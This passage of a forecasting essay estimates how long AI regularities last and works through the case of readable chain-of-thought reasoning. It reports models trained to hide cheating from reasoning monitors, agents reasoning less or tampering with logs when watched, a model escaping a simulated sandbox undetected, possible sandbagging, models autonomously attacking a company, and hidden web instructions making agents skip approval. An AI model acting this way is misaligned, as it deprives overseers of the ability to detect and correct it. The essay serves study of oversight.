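where Q is the number of attempts since the last record and n is the total so far. The first factor is Gott's rule. If a task has had 1,000 attempts and the last 100 set no record, the chance of another 100 without one is 1/2 × 1/1.1, or 45%. The clock here is attempts, so a stall may be short in calendar time if many more people, or AI agents, start working on the problem.

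### A poor reference class or none

The best argument for using a poor reference class is that a forecaster who refuses one still has to assume something about how long regularities last. Gott's rule, for example, implies a particular distribution of lifetimes without using any cases. Someone who disagrees can at least check and extend a list of cases.

Data from dissimilar cases can also improve a forecast. Many of Farmer and Lafond's cost records covered only 15 or 20 years, so separate estimates of how strongly good and bad years cluster in each technology would have been too noisy. They used a single value for all 53 technologies, although they thought the true values probably differed. They shared only this value, and estimated each technology's rate of improvement and volatility from its own record.

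However, a poorly chosen reference class can make a guess look like data. Sober's advice to get some data assumes that the data are relevant to the question, and the chance of lasting two more years ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the class. Someone who wants a regularity to last can pick a class that supports that conclusion without inventing any figures. Gott's rule leaves less room for this, though they can still choose the start date and how to measure time.

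The eight cases are not good enough to replace Gott's 50% for a two-year-old regularity in AI. They are more useful for showing how regularities end, whether through a physical limit, a new kind of technology or a better analysis of the same data. For a measured trend with a decade or more of figures, Farmer and Lafond's method is a better starting point than the cases or Gott's estimate, because it estimates how far off an extrapolation is likely to be.

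A researcher could build a better reference class for AI by listing every regularity that developers' safety policies relied on in a given year and following all of them, including the ones that nobody discusses any more. Each would enter the calculation at the age it had when the policy came out, which would remove most of the survivorship bias. If three of ten such regularities ended within two years, the estimated chance of lasting two years would be 70%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 93%. That range is still wide, but it would not depend on which regularities became famous.

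## Modelling what could end a regularity

Until somebody compiles such a list, a forecaster can think about what would make a regularity fail. Knowing even one possible cause, and roughly how often it occurs, can make a forecast better than one based only on the regularity's age.

### An unknown hazard rate

If a regularity has a constant but unknown hazard rate k, its chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). At a rate of 1 per year, it has a 0.7% chance of reaching age five, while at 0.05 per year it has a 78% chance. Anyone who sees it reach age five should therefore shift most of their belief towards the low rates and expect it to last longer than they did at the start.

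The mixed kettles show the same effect, but here there is only one regularity, and the mixture is in the observer's beliefs about it. Ord called this an epistemic Lindy effect, as opposed to an empirical one, which would show up in a table of actual lifetimes. No experiment can directly refute an epistemic effect, so Ord suggested asking which assumptions produce it.

In Ord's basic case, k is equally likely to take any value from 0 up to some maximum K. Averaging e^(−kt) over that range gives

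S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once e^(−Kt) is negligible, this is close to 1/(Kt), and the chance of lasting another s years is

S(t + s)/S(t) = t/(t + s),

which is Gott's rule. The maximum K cancels out. Even with a maximum as low as 2 per year, a two-year-old regularity has a 51% chance of lasting two more years, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

This derivation assumes a constant hazard rate that could be arbitrarily close to zero, but it doesn't require that we observe the regularity at a random moment. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions about the hazard rate changes and the overall size of the hazard is still unknown.

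| Hazard rate | Chance of two more years at age 2 | Chance of two more years at age 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 83% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 25% | 69% |
| Constant, and known to be at least 0.1 per year | 41% | 68% |
| Doubles every year | 20% | 25% |

In the second row, a regularity's hazard rises every year, but an older regularity still has better prospects. Each year of survival is evidence that its hazard started out low, and this evidence outweighs the yearly rise.

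A known minimum rate has little effect on the forecast for a young regularity but largely determines it for an old one. If the rate is at least ε, the formula becomes e^(−εs) × t/(t + s). With a minimum of 0.1 per year, the median remaining time is 1.5 years at age two and 5.8 years at age 50, and it can never exceed 6.9 years. A forecaster who can assign a rate to a single cause can use it as the minimum, because other causes can only add to it.

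When the hazard doubles every year, a regularity of any age has at most a 25% chance of lasting two more years, and its median remaining time is at most one year. The cumulative-compute clock gave such short forecasts for the same reason.

### A record of past failures

A forecaster who has seen comparable regularities fail can do better than treating every rate up to K as equally likely. Dorsch (2026), in a blog post that is also called *The Lindy Effect*, described beliefs about the hazard rate with a gamma distribution, in which the weight on each rate k is proportional to

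k^(a−1) × e^(−bk).

The average rate is a/b, and a larger a means more confidence about it. Surviving to age t multiplies each weight by e^(−kt), which simply turns b into b + t. Averaging the chance of surviving s more years over these updated beliefs gives

((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a.

We can read a as the number of failures in b years of comparable experience. The b years are summed across regularities, so ten regularities watched for two years each provide 20. With three failures in 20 years, a regularity that has held for two years has a (22/24)³, or 77%, chance of lasting two more. Its median remaining time is 5.7 years.

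| Age | Chance of two more years, given 3 failures in 20 years | Chance under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 76% | 20% |
| 2 years | 77% | 50% |
| 9 years | 82% | 82% |
| 50 years | 92% | 96% |

While the regularity is young, its age hardly matters, because two years of survival add little to 20 years of other experience. Ord made a similar point about human life tables, which contain so many deaths that one more person's survival barely changes the estimates. Gott's rule is the special case where a is 1 and b is 0, so the regularity's age is the only evidence.

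Reading a as a count of failures assumes that, before seeing the record, the forecaster treated every order of magnitude of the hazard rate as equally likely. A forecaster who started from Ord's flat range should add one to a, which lowers the 77% to 71%. The choice of comparable cases matters more, since three failures in five years instead of 20 would give 47%.

A forecaster who only half trusts the comparison can halve both numbers, to 1.5 failures in 10 years. This mainly makes distant forecasts less certain. The chance of 20 more years rises from 14% to 23%, while the chance of two more years stays almost the same, at 79%.

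Dorsch pointed out that the model fails when the hazard rate changes over time. A car from 2005 that has never broken down is probably a good car, but it is also wearing out. The hazard that rises in proportion to age still produces a Lindy effect, but cars are different because we know roughly how long they last, so we can't conclude from one car's good record that its hazard is close to zero.

### Adding up separate causes

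If any one of several causes would end a regularity, the total hazard rate is the sum of the rates for each cause. A forecaster can therefore estimate each rate separately and let some rise while others stay flat.

Suppose that for two years a company's AI agents have always asked a person before spending money. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Cause | Hazard in the next year | Hazard in the year after |
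|---|---|---|
| Accident: a software update removes the request by mistake | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Optimisation pressure: training rewards agents for finishing sooner | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Adversaries: hidden instructions on web pages make agents skip the request | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Developer's decision: the company drops the request because customers find it annoying | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |
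| Total | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The chance that the regularity lasts one year is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the chance that it lasts two is e^(−1.2), or 30%. Hazard rates can be added together, but treating their sum as a probability would give an impossible 120% chance of failure within two years.

The list also shows what a change of policy would achieve. If the company committed to keeping the request for two years, and kept its word, the chance of the regularity lasting that long would rise from 30% to 43%.

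The row for "anything else" is easy to leave out, and leaving it out would raise the two-year figure to 37%. Two of the eight technical regularities in the earlier table, the constant failure rate for AI agents and OpenAI's recipe for dividing compute, ended because of better analysis. A list of technical threats would probably have missed both.

The rates are also uncertain. If the true total rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 times the figure in the table, the chance that the regularity lasts two years is 36% instead of 30%. Surviving the first year would then be evidence for the lower rate, as in Ord's basic case. But how much we learn from survival depends on the kind of cause that could end the regularity.

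### What age reveals about each kind of cause

A regularity's age is most informative about the risk that an accident will end it. Accidents often happen at a fairly steady rate, so a long record without one is good evidence that they are rare. If the company has released 100 updates without losing the request, Laplace's rule gives about a 1% chance that the next update will lose it.

Optimisation pressure comes from a process that rewards something at odds with the regularity. Agents that ask less often before making purchases finish more tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks also reinforces asking less, even though nobody at the company wants that. The hazard depends on how strong this training is and how long it runs. It may also build up gradually, so measuring how often the regularity holds is more useful than knowing how long it has held. A drop from asking before 99.9% of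 purchases two models ago to 99% now is more informative than the fact that agents have "always" asked.

Adversaries search for the weakest point, and they can share whatever works. Two years without a successful attack is reassuring only if people were trying. Perhaps nobody tried because the agents had access to very little money, in which case the hazard will rise as soon as the company gives them more. Attackers may also hide their successes, so the regularity could end before the forecaster finds out.

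A regularity's age is least informative when a developer's decision could end it. A company can have no reason to drop a practice for years and then have a strong one within weeks, perhaps because a competitor has dropped it or a cheaper alternative has appeared. The practice's age shows that the company has so far had reasons to keep it. Current costs, contracts and stated plans are much better evidence about whether those reasons will last.

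A developer's decision can also change the other rates. For example, training the agents harder increases the optimisation pressure but does not itself remove the request. The forecaster should count that decision only in the rate for optimisation pressure, not as a separate cause.

### Survival under weak pressure

A regularity that has survived only weak training or a few half-hearted attacks may not survive strong ones, just as a bridge that has carried only cyclists for ten years may not be able to carry a lorry.

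If stronger pressure multiplies the hazard rate by r, each future year counts as r years of past experience, and the gamma-exponential formula becomes

((b + t)/(b + t + rs))^a.

With three failures in 20 years, the two-year-old regularity had a 77% chance of lasting two more years. That chance falls to 49% if the pressure triples the hazard, and to 14% if the pressure multiplies it by ten. All three forecasts use the same age and failure record, so an error in the multiplier r can matter more than an error in either of those.

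Some things fail only when the load passes a threshold, so surviving the same load again gives no further evidence of their strength. Ten thousand cyclists crossing the bridge show only that it can hold the heaviest of them. If that cyclist weighed 100 kilograms with the bicycle, someone who knew nothing else about bridges and applied Gott's rule to weight would give the bridge a 0.5% chance of holding a 20-tonne lorry.

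A recent example comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers often can't prove that a problem is hard to solve, so they assume it is and work out what else would then be hard. Three of the best-known assumptions had held for decades until October 2026, when researchers and AI companies published AI-discovered algorithms that refuted all three.

The first concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and an algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.62ⁿ, according to Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the 1999 conjecture that the time needed must always grow exponentially with n. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new algorithms from OpenAI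 and Anthropic have running times whose exponent grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n.

The other two assumptions concern 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, and researchers had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

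Under Gott's rule, the 27-year-old Exponential Time Hypothesis had about a 4% chance of being refuted within a year. But that estimate was based on 27 years of human effort. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches similar to the one that eventually worked on 3SUM and failed. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm in one session with no human input, after an employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The algorithm builds on a method from 1982 and an identity from 1981, so the assumptions probably survived in part because people had explored only a little of what the existing tools could do.

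Nobody has measured how AI effort compares with earlier human effort. If one year of AI research equalled the previous 27 years of work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis would have a 50% chance of surviving that year under Gott's rule, instead of 96%.

Knowing how one attack works also gives only limited help in predicting the next. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their method did not seem to threaten the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the 1999 assumption, and suggested that refuting it might take different techniques. The 3-SAT algorithms used such techniques to refute it later the same month.

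These assumptions differ from most regularities in AI because they were false all along. The problems were just as easy before somebody found the faster algorithms in October 2026. In that respect, the assumptions are more like the constant failure rate for AI agents than the growth in clock speed.

In practice, the problems are about as hard as before. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) found that no "grid algorithm", the type it analysed, would gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. Lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, even if each step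 took no longer than before.

Brunner and colleagues proposed returning to a slightly weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only larger savings in the exponent, and the new algorithms do not refute it. Many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this older hypothesis, in a slightly weaker form. If AI systems now try hard for a year to refute it and fail, that may be better evidence for it than the 36 years it has already lasted.

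## Worked case: legible chain of thought

On 15 July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published a list of ways models' reasoning could stop being useful to a monitor. Researchers have since measured several of them, so readable reasoning is a good case for comparing a forecast based on causes with one based on how long the regularity has already held.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A Transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, for this token and all earlier ones, but not from the layers above. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass.

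Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each step of a calculation takes one layer and depends on the step before. A calculation of 80 steps fits into one pass. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write something down at least nine times along the way. Researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in one pass its depth, as Hashim (2026) explained in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

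*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a simple puzzle. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to say where each letter ends up after a series of swaps. When the models wrote out the arrangement after every swap, the best one was right almost every time, even after 24 swaps. When they had to answer immediately, none of the 12 models that could do the task at all beat chance (one in 24) on puzzles with four or more swaps.

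This need to write does not guarantee that harmful reasoning will be visible. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so the text could look harmless while the incriminating part happens inside the model. Some harmful actions also don't require long reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

Even so, the text has been very useful in practice. In July 2026, several OpenAI models acting on their own attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford noted that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

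### The causes named in July 2025

| Cause | How it could make the text less useful to a monitor |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Training rewards right answers, however the model reaches them, so the text can drift away from ordinary English |
| Direct training on the reasoning | Developers reward short or inoffensive reasoning, and the text stops reflecting how the model reaches its answers |
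| Indirect pressure | Training the final answers to look good also changes the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both |
| New architectures | The model does long calculations internally |
| Greater ability | The model can do more in its head, so fewer tasks require writing |
| Awareness of monitoring | The model leaves things out or disguises them |

Indirect pressure can be hard to notice. If a developer uses a monitor to find and fix faults in its training tasks, the faults that remain are the ones the monitor missed. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less, even though nobody rewarded them for it.

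The first four causes made up the paper's main list. Korbak and colleagues more briefly mentioned two others, greater ability and awareness of monitoring, mostly among the limitations near the end. By December 2026, those two had the most supporting evidence.

### Training against the reasoning text

In 2025 Baker and colleagues tested what happens when developers train directly on the chain of thought. Xin summarised that this training can produce obfuscation, in which a model's reasoning no longer reveals its misbehaviour.

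In a later experiment, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating. Since they chose this version for its concealment, the figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

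Milder pressure does less damage. Anwar and colleagues also rewarded a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for keeping its reasoning short. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. After 200 rounds of training, the average grade on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expected that enough pressure of this kind would do harm. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

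The amount of training pressure on the reasoning matters, but nobody has established how much is safe. To estimate a hazard rate, a forecaster therefore needs to know how hard and for how long developers train on the reasoning, not just that they sometimes do.

### Control over the reasoning

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* study supported the company's finding that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully damaged monitorability at the scale then in use. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the test data and the code for the study's main measure, g-mean², which multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that gets 90% of both right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

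The next study, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), was also reassuring. It measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks that paired a standard test question with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" or "avoid these keywords". The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

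OpenAI tested whether models could obey a rule about lowercase letters in their reasoning, as a stand-in for hiding a plan. The two tasks differ, but the theory was that a model that can't control harmless features of its reasoning probably can't disguise harmful ones. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

OpenAI also found that controllability rose with model size but fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model trained on mathematics, reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. A forecaster in March could reasonably have concluded that more training of this kind would keep the reasoning honest.

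GPT-6 Astra overturned that conclusion six months later. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed 1.7% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control also increased during training.

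In November, Pachocki's team at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. A test on a single small model in March had found the opposite, but that result evidently did not carry over to the largest models. Controllability did work as an early warning, however, as OpenAI had also proposed in March.

Astra's reasoning remained readable. In one test, the model had to solve an unrelated maths problem while working on its main task, without alerting the monitor. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions, and was checking for stray maths, caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra could not hide reasoning it needed to write down, so evasion might be largely limited to tasks it could do without writing.

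*Astra is hard to monitor* objected that text can help with a harmful plan without revealing it. For example, someone plotting a revolt can keep useful train times in a notebook even if the police read it. This seems right, so a model's written reasoning could support longer harmful tasks than the maths test suggests.

The weakening matters more when misbehaviour leaves little trace in a model's actions. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 warning, said that they still worked reliably. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. For example, OpenAI thought it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately and secretly did badly on a test.

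### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The AI Security Institute has tested models from several companies before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports the results and states that some of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

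The institute's most striking result came from giving models maths problems without letting them write out any working. Researchers measured difficulty by how long each problem would take a student who is good at competition maths. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond about six minutes.

This figure may be too high. *Astra is hard to monitor* described an earlier estimate of about 30 minutes, which the institute had produced for the system card with limited time for testing. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. A model that had already seen the answers would need less reasoning, written or unwritten. The commentary gave five to nine minutes as the figure expected from Astra's general ability.

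Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Another experiment tested whether models could escape a sandbox undetected by a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

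This experiment matters for any safety plan that would rely on watching actions if the reasoning became uninformative, though it provides no direct evidence about readable reasoning. Reasoning and actions both seem to be becoming weaker evidence at the same time.

Models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them about a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that, for Astra, this reduction was greatest when the model was doing something it should not.

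凤凰网科技 reported that Google DeepMind had also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning was still transparent when they did, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. The institute thought monitoring was still useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself.

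### Better base models need less text

Pachocki's team studied two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can do without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. They found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning.

This cause is particularly hard to remove because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, whereas a developer can choose not to grade the reasoning text or not to adopt a new architecture. Two of the three regularities that safety plans rely on are therefore in tension. If performance keeps improving smoothly with scale, models will need to write down less of their reasoning on any given task. Multiplying the probabilities that each regularity lasts, as if they were independent, would overestimate the chance that both do.

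A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its reasoning still has to write when a task takes much longer. But as models do more reasoning without writing, there are fewer tasks for which the written reasoning has to contain the important steps. Whether the most dangerous tasks are still among them depends on how much reasoning those tasks take, which Korbak and colleagues left as an open question.

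### Recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before the system card came out, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs information through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. It can therefore do more steps in one pass without more layers, which makes a smaller and cheaper model perform better. Astra's design was at least a mild form of one of the architectural changes that Korbak and colleagues had warned about.

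The public evidence supports some claims about Astra much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source reported it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and the company's researchers said they had limited its use |
| Astra's depth is less than twice that of GPT-4, a model from 2023 | Pachocki stated this publicly, without giving details of the design |
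| Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI's own tests show it |
| Recurrent depth caused the decline | Critics suspect that it contributed. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence |

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from doing all its thinking internally. In the earlier example, if the depth doubled from 100 steps to 200, the model would still have to write down at least four results during a 1,000-step calculation, down from nine.

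It is less clear that recurrent depth had no effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* argued that the decline was larger than earlier trends in ability would predict, so something else must have changed. The commentary suggested several possible causes, including the architecture and the training data, which now contains many examples of AI companies monitoring reasoning. Contaminated test problems could also explain part of the jump in unwritten maths, though not the jump in controllability. The November study found that architecture can affect unwritten reasoning, but did not report how much of Astra's decline came from it.

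Many critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Kahn reported that several safety experts feared OpenAI would normalize the technique, leading other companies to copy it and take it further. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. According to Hashim, some people thought no company should take even a small step that might weaken monitoring, because the norm itself was valuable.

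Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write the 2025 warning. Pachocki replied to the critics that monitoring might well become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published a few days later, he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

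The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If architecture is the cause, the hazard depends largely on decisions that a few companies could reverse. If greater ability is the cause, the hazard will keep rising as models improve, whatever architecture those companies choose.

### Evidence that readable reasoning can last

Two papers from October 2026 give some grounds for optimism. Xin used the box puzzle to test whether models rely on what they write. After a model had written several steps, Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the altered step, the model must have been using the text.

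In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest (14 billion) did so 97% to 100% of the time. Two other families showed the same pattern. Across all 25 models that Xin tested, reliance on the text rose almost exactly in line with the ability to track the boxes. Part of this is expected, because a model that can't follow the swaps can't follow an altered swap either. But the larger models also relied on the text more when Xin counted only problems where each model's own steps had been correct.

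These results are compatible with the AI Security Institute's, because Xin studied a task that the models could not do without writing, while the institute measured how many tasks models can do without it. On puzzles with only two swaps, though, the share that the post-trained Qwen3 models in Xin's study solved without writing rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. Larger models seem to need their text less often, but to rely on it more when they do need it. Xin's result is weak evidence about a model like Astra, because the models were much smaller than the leading ones and Xin switched off their extended reasoning.

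Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability by training for it. Their method has a model answer each question several times, with new reasoning each time. It then rewards reasoning that makes the answer more predictable. Leaving out a correction for the length of the answer, the reward is

log (p / p̄),

where p is the probability of the answer given the reasoning that led to it, and p̄ is its average probability across all the pieces of reasoning for that question. If p is 0.8 and p̄ is 0.2, the reasoning is informative and earns log 4. If the reasoning is empty filler that would fit any answer, p equals p̄ and the reward is zero.

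A model could cheat by inventing a private code that predicts its answers but means nothing to a reader. The method discourages this by penalising changes to the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning. It also does not use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

The method repaired much of the damage in the models that Anwar and colleagues had deliberately made harder to monitor.

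| Model | After the damage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide cheating | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheating, with 2.9% false alarms | Monitor catches 37.4%, with 3.9% false alarms |
| Trained to reason briefly, on science questions | Grade of 3.48, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the saving in length kept |
| Trained to reason briefly, on competition maths | Grade of 3.63, down from 3.87 | 24% of the loss recovered, with 73% of the saving in length kept |

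Longer reasoning explains little of the first result. When Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded the model for writing more, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. The method also improved monitoring of undamaged models. But a monitor that catches 37% of the cheating still misses most of it, and improving the written reasoning does not remove a model's ability to work without it.

If developers can restore monitorability, its loss may not be permanent, but a survival function treats every loss as final. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether readable reasoning that disappears in one model and returns in the next has ended or only been interrupted.

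### Scoring the forecast of July 2025

Suppose that someone had used Gott's rule on the day Korbak and colleagues published their warning. Counting from the first public reasoning models in September 2024, readable reasoning was 10 months old, so the rule gave it a median of 10 more months. The AI Security Institute published its results 16.6 months later. The chance of an end by then was

16.6/(10 + 16.6) = 62%.

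Counting from January 2022 instead gives a median of about three and a half more years and a 29% chance.

To score these forecasts, we have to decide whether the regularity ended. The earlier example condition for a sharp end was a leading developer announcing a flagship model whose long reasoning people cannot read. No leading developer has done this, and Astra's limited use of recurrent depth does not qualify. The condition for gradual weakening was a named monitor catching under 80% of misbehaviour for two flagship models in a row. The evidence does not establish this either, because the clearest figures measure unwritten reasoning and controllability, not the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches. OpenAI's sharp decline in monitorability also appeared in only one model, since its predecessor Sol was much easier to monitor.

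By these conditions, readable reasoning had weakened by 2 December 2026 but had not ended. Under a stricter condition, that no OpenAI flagship can follow more than a fifth of instructions about its own reasoning, the regularity would have ended in September 2026.

A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the regularity ends and 0 if it survives. Lower scores are better.

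| Forecast | Chance of an end | Score if it has not ended | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age counted from September 2024 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Age counted from January 2022 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first forecast, which has the better-justified start date, gave the regularity a 38% chance of surviving, and the second gave it 71%. It did survive, but this is very little evidence against the first forecast, because survival was only about 1.9 times as likely under the second. If we counted the weakening as an end, the evidence would favour the first forecast by about as much.

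Measuring age differently would have made a bigger difference. If base models' perplexity drives the decline, a forecaster could measure age by how far perplexity has fallen. In the OpenAI figures described earlier, the logarithm of perplexity fell about seven times as fast from early 2026 as before. By that measure, most of the aging since September 2024 happened in 2026, and Gott's rule would have put the chance of an end by December at nearly 90%. Nobody could have calculated this in July 2025, before the acceleration, but it shows why a forecast in calendar months can go wrong when the cause of failure speeds up.

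The age-based forecast was also extremely wide, with a 95% interval for the remaining time of eight days to 32 years from September 2024. It was no help in deciding which of the causes to worry about or what to measure.

The list of causes was much more useful for that. Korbak and colleagues recommended testing how well models reason without writing, and this was one of the measures that later changed most. But the list had no rates or dates, so a reader could not tell whether to expect trouble in six months or ten years. The age gave a rough answer. A median of ten months was a reason to test again within a year and not to assume that readable reasoning would last through a long research programme. Someone could have reached the same conclusion by noticing that developers release several major models a year, each of which might use new training methods.

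Later forecasts based on causes predicted the direction of change well but were still vague about timing. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It rated how likely the main ones were to happen before AI systems fully automate AI research, which has no set date. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally would become dominant. Seven months later, the institute published measurements showing that some properties had weakened faster than it had expected.

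*Astra is hard to monitor* made a more definite forecast in September 2026. It argued that if greater ability alone explained the decline, this kind of monitoring was unlikely to survive another year without active efforts to improve it. The regularity was then two years old, so Gott's rule gave only a 33% chance that it would end within a year. The forecasts differ because only the commentary took the recent decline into account.

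### Why the warning appeared when it did

Gott's rule also requires that the forecaster's reason for looking at the regularity has nothing to do with its age. The warning of July 2025 fails this test. Its full title calls chain-of-thought monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity", and it was written largely because the opportunity was new. The guests in Gott's wedding example fail for the same reason, since they are there because the marriage is just beginning.

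From the age of 10 months, they could infer little more than that the total duration would be at least 10 months. With the Jeffreys prior, that is not enough for a usable forecast, so they had no good reason to believe the 62%. An insurer that reviewed every technology it covered each July, and happened to reach this one, could have defended the figure more easily.

By December 2026 readable reasoning has begun to weaken, which gives people a different reason to ask how long it will last. Counting from September 2024, Gott's rule gives a 47% chance that it ends within two years. That is probably too low, because the rule doesn't account for the results for Astra or the finding that better base models need to write less.

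## Worked case: scaling laws and capability trends

If better base models need less written reasoning, then how much of their reasoning people can read in the future depends partly on how fast base models improve. People loosely call that improvement "scaling", but the word covers three separate regularities, any of which could end while the others continue.

| Regularity | What it relates | State in December 2026 |
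|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Loss and training compute | No public sign of failure, but the latest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't test it |
| Loss as a guide to capability | Test scores and loss | Unreliable since reinforcement learning became important in 2024 |
| Time-horizon trend | Length of task and date | Still exponential, but faster than before |

### How loss falls with compute

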